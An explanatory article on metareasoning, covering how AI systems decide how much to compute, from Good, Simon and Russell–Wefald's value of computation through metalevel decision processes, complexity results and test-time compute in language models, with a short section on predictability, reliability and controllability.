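# Metareasoning in general-purpose AI: how systems decide how much to compute, and what that means for safety

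## Deciding how long to think

The value of further reasoning depends on the question and on how much reasoning a language model has already done. A model asked for the capital of Australia can answer "Canberra" immediately, and ten more seconds of reasoning would add nothing. If it is asked why a payroll program crashes on the last day of some months, ten more seconds may let it find the faulty line of code instead of guessing. Early in that search, a second of reasoning can rule out several causes. Once the model has found the fault and tested a repair, further reasoning takes time and money without improving the repair.

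Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop computing and act. A general-purpose system has to make these decisions because no single amount of computation suits both answering a geography question and diagnosing a payroll fault.

### Object level and meta level

A system reasons about the problem itself at the object level and about how to do that reasoning at the meta level. *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008) places a ground level beneath both, the world in which the system acts. The object level receives information about the world through perception and selects actions in it. The meta level monitors the object-level reasoning and controls it. In the payroll case, editing the file happens at the ground level, working out which line mishandles the date is object-level reasoning, and deciding to stop reading and try an edit is a meta-level decision.

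The choice between acting and reasoning further is the most basic one in the field. Cox and Raja illustrate it with a planning program that always has a current best plan. The program must estimate whether the improvement it expects from more planning outweighs what it loses by delaying action. If so, it keeps planning; otherwise, it carries out the plan it has.

The two levels can run in one program or in two. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps) in which workers do the task and a separate controller assigns the work. They give the example of a mathematical proof whose main argument looks sound but whose central lemma nobody has verified. The agent can try to prove the lemma, have a second worker check the existing argument, or switch to a new approach. Each option uses computation, and a bad choice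 can lead the agent to continue a failed approach or discard a correct answer.

An ordinary reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and this text mixes object-level and meta-level work. A line of arithmetic is object-level, and a line proposing to check the arithmetic on a smaller case is meta-level. The model may begin its answer without writing that it has decided to stop reasoning.

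### Planning, confidence and metacognition

According to the *Review of Metareasoning*, which discusses a 2011 book on the subject, people have applied the term "metareasoning" to many different ideas and techniques. Three related concepts cause most of the confusion.

Planning is usually object-level reasoning. For example, a plan to read the error log, inspect the date function and then edit it is about the payroll program. Deciding whether that plan is good enough to start on or needs another minute of thought is metareasoning, because it is about the planning itself.

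A model might be 60 per cent confident in a diagnosis, but whether it should keep thinking also depends on how much computation that would take and how likely it is to change the diagnosis. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds for stopping a reasoning model. The upper one stops the model when it is confident, which risks a wrong answer, and the lower one stops it when the problem looks unsolvable, which risks giving up too soon.

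Metacognition is the broadest of these notions and includes any knowledge or regulation of one's own thinking, including memory. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe a train passenger who doubts that she memorised the right station and may ask another rider. In another of their examples, an engineer starts designing a bridge because she judges from experience that she can solve the problem, then looks for a better design because her first one feels only moderately right. She is monitoring her thinking when she senses how right the design is, and controlling it when she decides to continue. Cox and Raja count both monitoring and control as metareasoning. In the narrower sense of deciding what to compute, metareasoning is only the control, which relies on information from monitoring. A model that correctly reports that it is weak at long multiplication shows metacognition, and it engages in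 metareasoning when it uses that knowledge to decide to call a calculator.

AI researchers took up metacognition in the 1970s, according to *Thinking about Thinking*, an essay from the IEAI, an institute at the Technical University of Munich. They had found that early expert systems, programs built from specialists' knowledge, needed a second layer of knowledge to oversee the first. The theory of how much to compute came instead from economics and statistics.

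### From bounded rationality to the control of computation

Economists had long modelled people as having complete information and being able to work out the best choice, however hard the calculation. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing this model with one of behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Much of his work concerned "satisficing", which means deliberating until an option meets a preset standard and then stopping. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this work described real behaviour well but gave no general prescription for designing an agent.

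In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. The classical theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, and so to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not show it.

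I. J. Good, another statistician, drew a distinction that addressed the problem, at least in outline. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory, however much time or computation the reasoning takes. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", a phrase Russell and Subramanian quote from a 1971 paper. (Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) trace the two types back to Good's work of 1952, and his use of the approach in game-playing programs to 1968. A chess program is a natural case, since it must choose which lines of play to examine before it has to move.

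Artificial intelligence needed an account of how long to think because much of its theory ignored time. A program could count as rational if it eventually returned the choice that would have been right when it started. Russell and Subramanian write that a chess program of this kind will find the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Starting in 1987, Eric Horvitz developed methods for controlling computation when time and memory are scarce, and he and his colleagues applied them to medicine. In one of their examples, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. The program can refine its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but each refinement takes time. Putting her on a ventilator needlessly may lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal disease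 such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure, delay exposes her to cardiac arrest. The program must therefore decide whether a better estimate is worth the delay.

In work that led to a 1991 paper, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the decision of how long to think as a choice about each individual computation. Their method does part of the metareasoning in advance, so that a running program can quickly estimate how one more computation would affect the action it is set to take. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) cites work from 2024 that applies the same objective to language models. That objective is the value of a computation, meaning the improvement it should bring to the final decision minus a penalty for the resources it uses.

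### How a language model spends computation

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer makes one pass through the model's network, taking account of the text so far, and adds the new token to the text. A pass takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, which grows somewhat as the text lengthens. An ordinary model cannot extend the computation for a single token, so to compute more, it has to write more or someone has to run it again.

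A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter in use to generate each token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters in use would therefore need about 1 trillion operations to generate five tokens about Canberra, and about 4,000 trillion to generate 20,000 tokens of debugging. These figures exclude the operations needed to read the request.

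The computation a model does when someone uses it is called test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation that went into training. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model write a longer reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate reasoning. The model can draw on earlier steps in the trace when it writes later ones, so a model debugging a crash can list possible causes and then work through them.

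A system can also use more computation by sampling several answers. Most systems choose each token partly at random, so repeated runs on the same question can give different answers, and a vote or a separate check can then select one. Zhang calls longer traces serial depth and multiple samples parallel width. A trace twice as long takes about twice as long to write, whereas two answers generated on two machines take about as long as one and use twice the computation. Dahal and colleagues also list repeated critique and revision, in which a model criticises a draft and then rewrites it.

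A tool call is a model's written request for another program to do something, such as search the web or run a test. The model receives the result as text. A tool can supply information that the model couldn't get by reasoning, such as the actual error message from the payroll program. Tools can also change things, and Dahal and colleagues note that a coding worker may modify its environment as it goes, so a single session can include both reasoning and acting. The model may use the same channel to request a test on a copy of the data, which helps it think, and the deletion of old payroll records, which is an action in the world.

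Finally, a system can pass the question to a larger model, which uses more compute for an answer of the same length because it does more arithmetic per token.

These options make "how long" an imprecise measure, because tokens, seconds, money and arithmetic can vary independently. Dahal and colleagues gave the agents they compared the same allowance of model calls, but caution that this does not imply equal tokens, delay or arithmetic.

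### Who decides the amount

Four parties can have a hand in how much computation a request receives.

| Who decides | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | In training, before the model reaches users | Rewards and examples that shape how long the model tends to reason |
| The product | When a request arrives | Defaults: which model answers, how willing it is to think, how many tokens it may spend |
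| The user | Before or with the request | A setting, a stated limit, or an instruction such as "check this carefully" |
| The model | While it works | Continuing, checking again, calling a tool, or beginning the answer |

The developer's influence comes largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards each attempt, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a reasoning model, an attempt is typically a whole reasoning trace with its answer, and the reward often depends on whether the answer is correct. This training resembles the advance preparation in Russell and Wefald's method, since the developer does it once and the model uses the result at every request.

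A product's defaults matter most to people who never change them. A company that offers a free chat service may send short questions to a small model and cap the number of tokens for every reply. Where users can choose, they may get an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, or a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model can use. Wang and colleagues instead have the user state a tolerable error rate, which their procedure turns into stopping rules that determine how much the model computes.

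The model makes the remaining decisions. *When2Think* (2026) describes a single model that chooses whether to answer directly or deliberate, and how deeply to deliberate. It makes sense to leave some of the decision this late because, as *MetaCtrl* (2026) points out, the input alone gives limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need, so the value of further reasoning has to be reassessed as the work proceeds. The payroll fault, for example, may look like a one-line error until the third test fails, and neither the developer nor the user could have known that when they made their choices.

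If a model stops thinking early and misses a fault, the developer may have rewarded short answers too strongly, the company may have set a low default, the user may have picked the fastest option, or the model may have misjudged its own progress. The remedy depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the wrong answer alone because it looks the same in every case.

### Predictability, reliability and controllability

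Predictability is how well someone outside a system can forecast, before a run, what the system will do and what the run will cost. A manager who hands over the payroll fault would like to know whether the model will touch anything outside the payroll folder, and whether the bill will be a few cents or a few hundred dollars. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. A system could do that well even if its owner could not forecast the bill.

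A reliable system does its task correctly and consistently, even when conditions change, and limits the consequences of its failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into consistency across identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability in the narrow sense, and safety, which it ties to the severity of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the danger. It also recommends measuring the whole course of a task. A model that repairs the payroll program but opens confidential personnel files along the way would pass a test that checked only the repair.

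Predictability does not guarantee reliability. A model that mishandles every leap year is easy to forecast and still wrong.

Controllability is people's ability to set limits that a system keeps to, to intervene while it runs, and to take back control or stop it. The ISO/IEC specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is meant for uses that include deployments where human or other external oversight must reliably regain or share control. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also calls for evaluating recoverability and governability in systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. In the payroll case, an administrator who halts the model halfway through an edit may leave the program in a worse state than before, so a safe stop requires some way to restore the earlier version.

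## The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald based their definition of the value of a computation on earlier work in decision analysis. Howard showed in 1966 how to put a value on a piece of information before a decision, and Matheson applied the idea to computation in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012).

### Benefit minus cost

At any moment a system has a default action, the one it would take if it had to act immediately. A computation can change its beliefs about what the available actions are worth, and the new beliefs may favour a different action. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the chapter of Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* that defines the value of a computation:

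V(S) = [U(α<sub>S</sub>) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

- S is the computation, which may be one step or a sequence of steps.
- α is the default action before the computation, and α<sub>S</sub> is the action the system prefers after it.
- U is utility, a number for how good the outcome of an action is.
- |S| is the time the computation takes, and TC is the cost of that time.

The part in square brackets is the benefit. A system that knew the utilities exactly would have no reason to compute, so in practice it estimates them, and it compares both actions using its estimates after the computation. Suppose a test in the payroll case shows that the default repair would delete old records. The model then lowers its estimate of that repair's utility and switches to another repair. The benefit of the test is the difference between the two repairs' estimated utilities after the test. Before running the test,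 the model does not know the result, so it must average the benefit over all the results it considers possible.

The rule for controlling computation follows from the definition. The system performs the computation with the highest expected value, revises its estimates, and continues as long as some computation has a positive value. Then it takes the current default action.

Suppose action A is certain to be worth 10, while action B is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0, so its expected value is 8. A system that acts immediately chooses A and gets 10. Now suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. The system would choose B if it is worth 16 and A if B is worth 0, so its expected result is ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13, a benefit of 3. If the computation uses resources worth 1, its value is 2 and the system should perform it. If it uses resources worth 4, its value is −1 and the system should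 take A at once, even though there is an even chance that B is much better.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the benefit for the case where the new estimate could be any number. Write v for the value of the current best action, and p(x) for the probability density of the other action's estimate after the computation:

expected benefit = ∫<sub>v</sub><sup>∞</sup> p(x) (x − v) dx

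The integral starts at v because only results above v change the choice, and the gain from each is its distance above v. In the example, the result 16 contributes ½ × (16 − 10) = 3 and the result 0 contributes nothing. The calculation is reversed when the computation concerns the default action, because it then has value only if it might lower that action's estimate below the runner-up's.

### Computations that cannot change the choice

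If A were worth 17 instead of 10, finding out B's value would be worth nothing, because the system would choose A whatever it found. It would still be just as uncertain about B as before. Uncertainty is a reason to compute only when resolving it could change the system's action.

Game-playing programs rely heavily on skipping computations that could not change their choice of move. Suppose a program has found a move worth 5 and is now examining another move, to which the opponent has a reply that leaves the program with 2. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so this move is worth at most 2, and the program can skip the remaining replies. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, skips such positions while looking a fixed number of moves ahead. Russell derives the rule for skipping positions from the value of computation. A position is irrelevant if no change in its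 value could change which move the program currently considers best.

A program can also use the value of computation to rank the positions that remain. After looking at a few of the opponent's replies, Russell's program values the position slightly below the worst reply found so far, because an unexamined reply may be worse still. It can then estimate whether looking at one more reply is worthwhile. He tested the program at Othello against alpha-beta search, and both sides used the same function to evaluate positions. Against a search two moves deep, each side won 8 games, and the new program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, it won 6 games and lost 2, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Russell calls the results preliminary, and eight games are too few to establish which program plays better, but the sixtyfold saving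 in positions is unlikely to be due to chance.

### When one step is not enough

The benefit of a computation can depend on what the system computes next. A full calculation would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, which is rarely feasible. Russell and Wefald therefore introduced the single-step assumption, under which the system values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Later authors call such a system myopic.

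The assumption can fail badly. Suppose A is certain to be worth 13, while B is worth 24 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, so B's expected value is ¼ × 24 = 6. The system can check either condition. If the first check succeeds, B's expected value rises to 12, which is still less than 13. If it fails, B is worth 0. The system chooses A either way, so a single check has no benefit, and a myopic system will skip it even if it takes very little computation.

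If the system runs both checks, it gets 24 from B one time in four, when both conditions hold, and 13 from A otherwise. The expected result is ¼ × 24 + ¾ × 13 = 15.75, which is 2.75 more than it would get by acting immediately.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a manager must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado and can first run simulations of its impact. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard costs 20. The initial probability of such a hit is 10 per cent, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. Under the paper's assumed starting beliefs, one simulation without serious damage lowers the probability to 5 per cent. The expected cost of staying is then 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation is worth nothing. A second simulation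 without serious damage lowers the probability to about 3.3 per cent and the expected cost to 0.67, which makes staying the better choice. On average, running two simulations is worth about 0.29.

The myopic rule is right when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before. When that condition fails, the rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule would continue computing, the best possible rule would too. This holds only if the system's estimates and costs are correct.

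How much this matters depends on the problem. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and soundly beat an alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions.

### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues replaced the single-step assumption with a model of the whole course of deliberation. They used a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. In the metalevel version these parts describe thinking:

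- A state is what the system believes after the computations it has done so far.
- An action is either another computation or the decision to stop.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each result of a computation, in light of the earlier results.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected value of the action that then looks best.

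A policy is a rule that chooses, in each state, which computation to run next or whether to stop. Its value is the expected worth of the action finally taken, minus c times the expected number of computations. Working backwards from the states where nothing is left to compute gives the best policy. For the example with two conditions and c = 0.5 per check, this gives the following figures.

| Belief | Value of stopping now | Best choice | Value of the best choice |
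|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 24 | Stop and take B | 24 |
| One condition fails | 13 | Stop and take A | 13 |
| One holds, the other is unchecked | 13 | Check the other | ½ × 24 + ½ × 13 − 0.5 = 18 |
| Nothing checked | 13 | Check one | ½ × 18 + ½ × 13 − 0.5 = 15 |

The first check is worth 2 because it may make the second check very valuable. The system also saves money by stopping when the first check fails, so it makes 1.5 checks on average.

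*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) uses the same model to study language-model reasoning and explains why planning requires it. When a system plans, the value of exploring one branch depends on whether it will also explore the others, whereas when it only selects a strategy for each new problem, its choice on one problem does not affect the next.

Hay and colleagues also found that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information means learning immediately what every action is worth. In the example with two conditions, the limit is 2.75 ÷ 0.5 = 5.5 checks, well above the 1.5 that the best policy needs.

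The limit applies to the average, and a single run can exceed it. For example, a system might have to choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. It can simulate the second option any number of times. If it sees one success and then one failure, its beliefs and the value of the next simulation return to where they started, regardless of how much computation it has already used. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the best policy is to continue whenever successes and failures are equal, so a run can use more computation than the decision is worth. The chance of a long run falls exponentially with its length.

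Some problems do have a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. If success is worth 1, each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, and the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

For larger problems, Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. It considers any number of future computations, but only about one action at a time. In the example it would correctly start checking, since both conditions concern B. Hay and colleagues compared it with several other policies on a problem with 25 options. They measured how far each policy's result, minus a penalty for each simulation, fell short of the best option. The blinkered policy did best. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because soon no single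 simulation could change its choice.

### Why simulations differ from slot machines

Choosing which action to simulate resembles the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must decide which to play next. With each play, the gambler learns something about a machine but also wins or loses real money. A good strategy therefore balances learning about the machines against making money, and it avoids machines that seem to pay badly.

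In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári adapted a bandit strategy to game search. Their algorithm, UCT, became the core of a successful program for the board game Go. It simulates games to the end to decide which line of play to explore next. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing what to simulate is different from a bandit problem, because a simulated loss uses no more resources than a simulated win. For example, if a payroll model tests a doubtful repair on a copy of the data, the test takes the same few seconds whether the repair works or fails, but a failed repair on the live data would do damage.

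A program that treats simulations as plays on a slot machine neglects actions that currently look poor, even though a simulation might reveal that one of them is the best. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating, because bandit strategies are designed for an endless series of plays.

Choosing computations also differs mathematically from the classic bandit problem with independent machines, where later winnings count for slightly less than earlier ones. In that problem, a gambler can score each machine on its own record alone and always play the one with the highest score. No such score exists in general for computations. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, option X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the system knows the value of a third option. Finding out the value of X or Y subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. Which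 one the system should examine first depends on the third option, even though X and Y stay the same. If the third option is worth 0, the system should examine X first, because Y would still look best even if it turned out to be worth only 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, the system should examine Y first, because it can fall back on the third option if Y turns out badly.

Hay and colleagues tested a policy based on the value of information in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a small 9-by-9 board. The policy chose which immediate moves to simulate and used UCT deeper in the search. It also stopped early when further simulation seemed worth little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. At 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the version that used UCT throughout. The advantage was greatest for intermediate numbers of simulations. Stopping early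 led to poor moves when there were very few simulations, and the saved simulations were of little use later when there were very many.

### Learning to estimate the value

Finding the best policy usually takes too much computation, so a system needs a quick way to estimate the value of a computation. Callaway and colleagues developed a method for learning such an estimate. The true benefit of a computation, when the system follows it with the best further computations, lies between two simpler quantities. The lower is its benefit if the system acts immediately afterwards, which is the myopic estimate, and the upper is the benefit of perfect information. For the first check in the example with two conditions, these are 0 and 2.75.

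The method takes a weighted average of the two and a third quantity, the benefit of perfect information about only the unknowns that bear on the computation. It then subtracts a multiple of the penalty for running the computation. A program searches for good weights by making many practice decisions and measuring how well each set of weights performs after penalties. With any substantial weight on perfect information, a system would make the first check if the penalty for checking is small.

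Callaway and colleagues tried the method on three problems they call toy problems. In the first, the system can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes will occur. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The learned policy came within about 5 per cent of the best possible result at every penalty they tried for gathering evidence, and did 20 per cent better on average than the myopic policy.

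In the second problem, the system chose among two to five options with unknown success rates by simulating them. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree and could uncover the rewards along the way in exchange for a deduction from its result. The table gives the average result after deductions. For the planning problem, this is the average per step of the route.

| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
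|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Always computes as much as it can | 0.20 | −1.740 |
| Best possible | 0.660 | Known only for small trees |

The learned policy and the blinkered policy are nearly equal in the first column. Learning helped in planning, because one reward affects the value of several routes and the blinkered policy had to be adapted to handle this. On the small trees, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the best possible result. The policy that always computed as much as possible did worst on both problems, and in planning the penalty for its computation exceeded the reward from its routes.

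In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours to decide whether to evacuate each of 10 or 30 cities, and one simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. An even division is a weak baseline, since a sensible manager would concentrate on the cities where the right decision was unclear. Still, the result shows that the method can improve decisions enough to justify the few milliseconds spent choosing each simulation.

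In his doctoral thesis, *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay also had a program learn which computations to perform, this time in the board game Hex. The program started from UCT and learned policies that beat it when the number of computations was small.

### What the definition takes for granted

To value a computation, a system has to predict how the computation might change its beliefs. Horvitz and colleagues treat this prediction as a belief about a future belief. In their hospital example, a program computes the probability that a patient is in respiratory failure. Before it finishes, it has a range of possible answers, each with some probability. If it has to act now, it should use the average of those answers, weighted by their probabilities. The value of computing further depends on how the range may change, and on whether the new average could cross the threshold at which treatment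 becomes the better choice.

A system can estimate an action's average value correctly and still misjudge the range of values it could have. In the first example, B has an expected value of 8. An overconfident system might believe that B is worth between 7 and 9. It would conclude that no computation could raise its estimate of B above the value of A, so it would take A immediately and never discover that B is sometimes worth 16. Skipping the computation would also leave it with no evidence that it was overconfident.

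Russell's Othello program took the ranges for its predictions from statistics on earlier positions. Russell also suggests learning the value of a type of computation from how much it has improved past decisions. Both approaches rely on new problems resembling old ones. Callaway and colleagues' method assumes an exact model of the system's own computations, which they list as a limitation. Such a model is easy to supply when each computation is a simulation with two possible results, but a developer has no comparable model of what a language model will conclude after another thousand tokens.

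The system also has to know how much it loses by thinking longer. Hay and colleagues apply the same penalty to every computation and call this a simplification. Russell and Wefald also assume in their formula that the penalty for delay is the same whichever action the system eventually takes, which is not true in the hospital example. In Horvitz and colleagues' model, a ventilator helps a patient in respiratory failure less the longer the program delays, until treating her is no better than leaving her untreated. If she does not need the ventilator, the delay does her no harm. The expected harm from delay therefore depends on the probability that she is in respiratory failure, which the program is trying to work out.

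Callaway and colleagues also assume that computations have no effect on the outside world. A language model that runs a test on the live payroll system breaks this assumption. When deciding whether to run the test, it has to weigh any effect on the records as well as the time the test takes. If it counted only the time, it would run too many such tests.

Finally, the utilities have to be right. They determine both which action is chosen and how much computation goes into choosing it, so an error in them affects both. In the tornado problem, suppose someone enters the cost of failing to evacuate a stricken city as 1 instead of 20. Evacuation also costs 1, so it is never the better choice, however likely the damage. No simulation can change the decision, so the manager runs none and leaves everyone in place. At the true cost of 20, that decision has an expected loss of 2 for each city, twice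 the cost of evacuating.

Smaller errors have the same effect to a lesser degree. If the entered cost is 5, the first simulation is worth 0.175, because a result showing serious damage would lead the manager to evacuate. If the entered cost is 2, the same simulation is worth only 0.01. If each simulation costs 0.05, the manager would investigate only in the first case.

Exaggerating a harm can also cut thinking short, but it leads to a different action. With an entered cost of 1,000, staying would become the better choice only after at least 100 clear simulations, so the manager may well evacuate without running any. If the tornado misses, the evacuation is wasted. Understating the harm leaves people in the tornado's path, and a faster computer would not help, because at an entered cost of 1 even a free simulation has no value.

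## The cost of deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, which can use up the entire gain. In the earlier example, a system could spend 1 to find out what action B was worth and raise its average result from 10 to 12, after subtracting the 1. If it first spends 2.5 deciding whether to do this, its average result is 9.5, less than the 10 it would have got by taking action A immediately.

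### The regress argument

The system could avoid this loss if it knew in advance whether valuing the computation was worthwhile. But finding that out takes computation as well, and the same question arises again. As an argument, the difficulty has three premises:

1. Every computation costs something.
2. A rational system makes the best use of anything that costs something.
3. To find the best use of a computation, the system has to perform another computation.

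The other computation also uses resources, by premise 1, so the system has to find the best use of those too. This repeats without end, so a system that met the standard would never start on the payroll fault.

Philosophers have the same problem with theories of human rationality. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) reviews two strategies for solving it. One is to weaken the standard, so that a rational person need not do the best thing. The other is to judge behaviour indirectly, by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational.

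AI researchers have two similar replies. One is to deny premise 2 above some level of metareasoning, where a rough estimate or a fixed time limit is good enough, and to use little computation on the levels below. The other, bounded optimality, is to deny premise 3. Someone has to find a good use for the system's computation, but a designer can do it before the system runs.

### Metareasoning cheaply

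Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how a system should divide its time between metareasoning and carrying out a solution. Time spent on one is no longer available for the other. They split the total time t into three parts:

t = t<sub>e</sub> + t<sub>m</sub> + t<sub>mm</sub>

- t<sub>e</sub> is the time for executing the solution.
- t<sub>m</sub> is the time for metareasoning about how to solve the problem.
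- t<sub>mm</sub> is the time for working out how to divide the rest between the other two.

The regress ends because t<sub>mm</sub> is a constant, so the system has no decision to make about it.

Suppose a program has 31 seconds to search files for an error. It searches one file per second, but each second it spends planning beforehand raises that speed by 0.1 files per second. Metareasoning, which here means working out how best to divide the time between planning and searching, takes 1 second and leaves 30. The best division is 10 seconds of planning and 20 seconds of searching at two files per second, which covers 40 files. If the program skipped both metareasoning and planning, it would search 31 files. If it spent the second on metareasoning but then planned for 20 seconds, it would search only 30.

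The constant also has to be small. If working out the division took 11 seconds, the program could search at most 22.5 files, and it would do better to start searching immediately. A small constant is realistic only when the problem is simple enough for a quick calculation to give the best division.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general case, in which the world can change while a system plans. For example, gravity keeps acting on a drone while it plans. At each step, the system either makes the move its planning program currently recommends or lets the program run longer.

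They proved that finding the best rule for this choice is at most polynomially harder than planning, so it takes at most a fixed power of the planning program's running time. This is still too long to be useful. The system would have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which restarts the regress. The method in their proof also runs the planning program to the end, by which time the system no longer needs to know when to stop planning.

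Lin and colleagues therefore used an estimate. Their planning program keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal by each available move, and lowers these limits as it runs. The metareasoner assumes that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. It then estimates how likely the recommended move is to change and how much the change would save. The estimate is quick because it compares only the two most promising moves and looks one round ahead.

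The metareasoning gap measures how much a system could gain from metareasoning. It is the expected cost of following the policy the system starts with, divided by the expected cost under the best possible metareasoning. Nobody can compute the second cost in practice, but replacing it with the cost of the best policy if planning were free gives an upper limit on the gap.

They tested the metareasoner on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where winds push the agent around as it moves towards a goal.

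| World | Cost of starting policy | Cost of best policy if planning were free | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning leaves the agent in place; cost of planning varies | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Planning leaves the agent in place; cost of moving varies | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Planning and moving are very expensive on the first square | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
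| Wind moves the agent while it plans, with a helpful wind along the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the first two worlds, the metareasoner beat every simpler rule at every cost tested. The simpler rules included planning for a set number of rounds at the start and planning with a fixed probability at each step. Their best settings varied with the costs, while the metareasoner needed no tuning. In the third world, the metareasoner learned little from planning on the high-cost first square and moved on quickly, whereas the rule that planned only at the start did very badly.

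The fourth world was much harder for the metareasoner. While the agent planned, winds almost everywhere pushed it away from the goal, often into squares where it had no record of earlier planning on which to base an estimate. It then planned again and drifted further. Planning for one to three rounds at the start was close to the best possible. The metareasoner did much better in the fifth world, where the agent had more chances to recover, even though the measured gap at the starting square was smaller. That gap is therefore an imperfect guide to where metareasoning will help.

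Lin and colleagues tried more elaborate metareasoning by extending the estimate several rounds ahead, but errors accumulated and performance was poor. Their scores penalize moving and planning but don't separately penalize computing the estimate, which is reasonable only if the estimate is quick to compute.

### How hard the best allocation is to find

Such estimates are needed because there is probably no fast method that finds the best allocation in every case. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three basic metareasoning problems are at least NP-hard. A fast method for any of them would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

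In the first problem, a system divides its time among several tasks. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has from midnight until 5 am to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much it will save in each city for each amount of computing time. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours it can save 4, but only by giving no time to the first two cities and all six hours to the third.

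This problem is easy if each additional hour on a task always saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real programs often break this condition, for instance because they need setup time before they make any progress. They also note that faster methods may exist when the numbers are small.

In the second problem, a system chooses which options to evaluate before picking one, like a robot that can test several sites for metal but dig at only one. Finding the best first test is NP-hard even if the system can test each option only once and every result is −1, 0 or 1.

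In the third problem, a system chooses a series of tests to identify its situation. Suppose a robot has reached a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object into the gap and listening. This gives an expected value of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with the building test. In general, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

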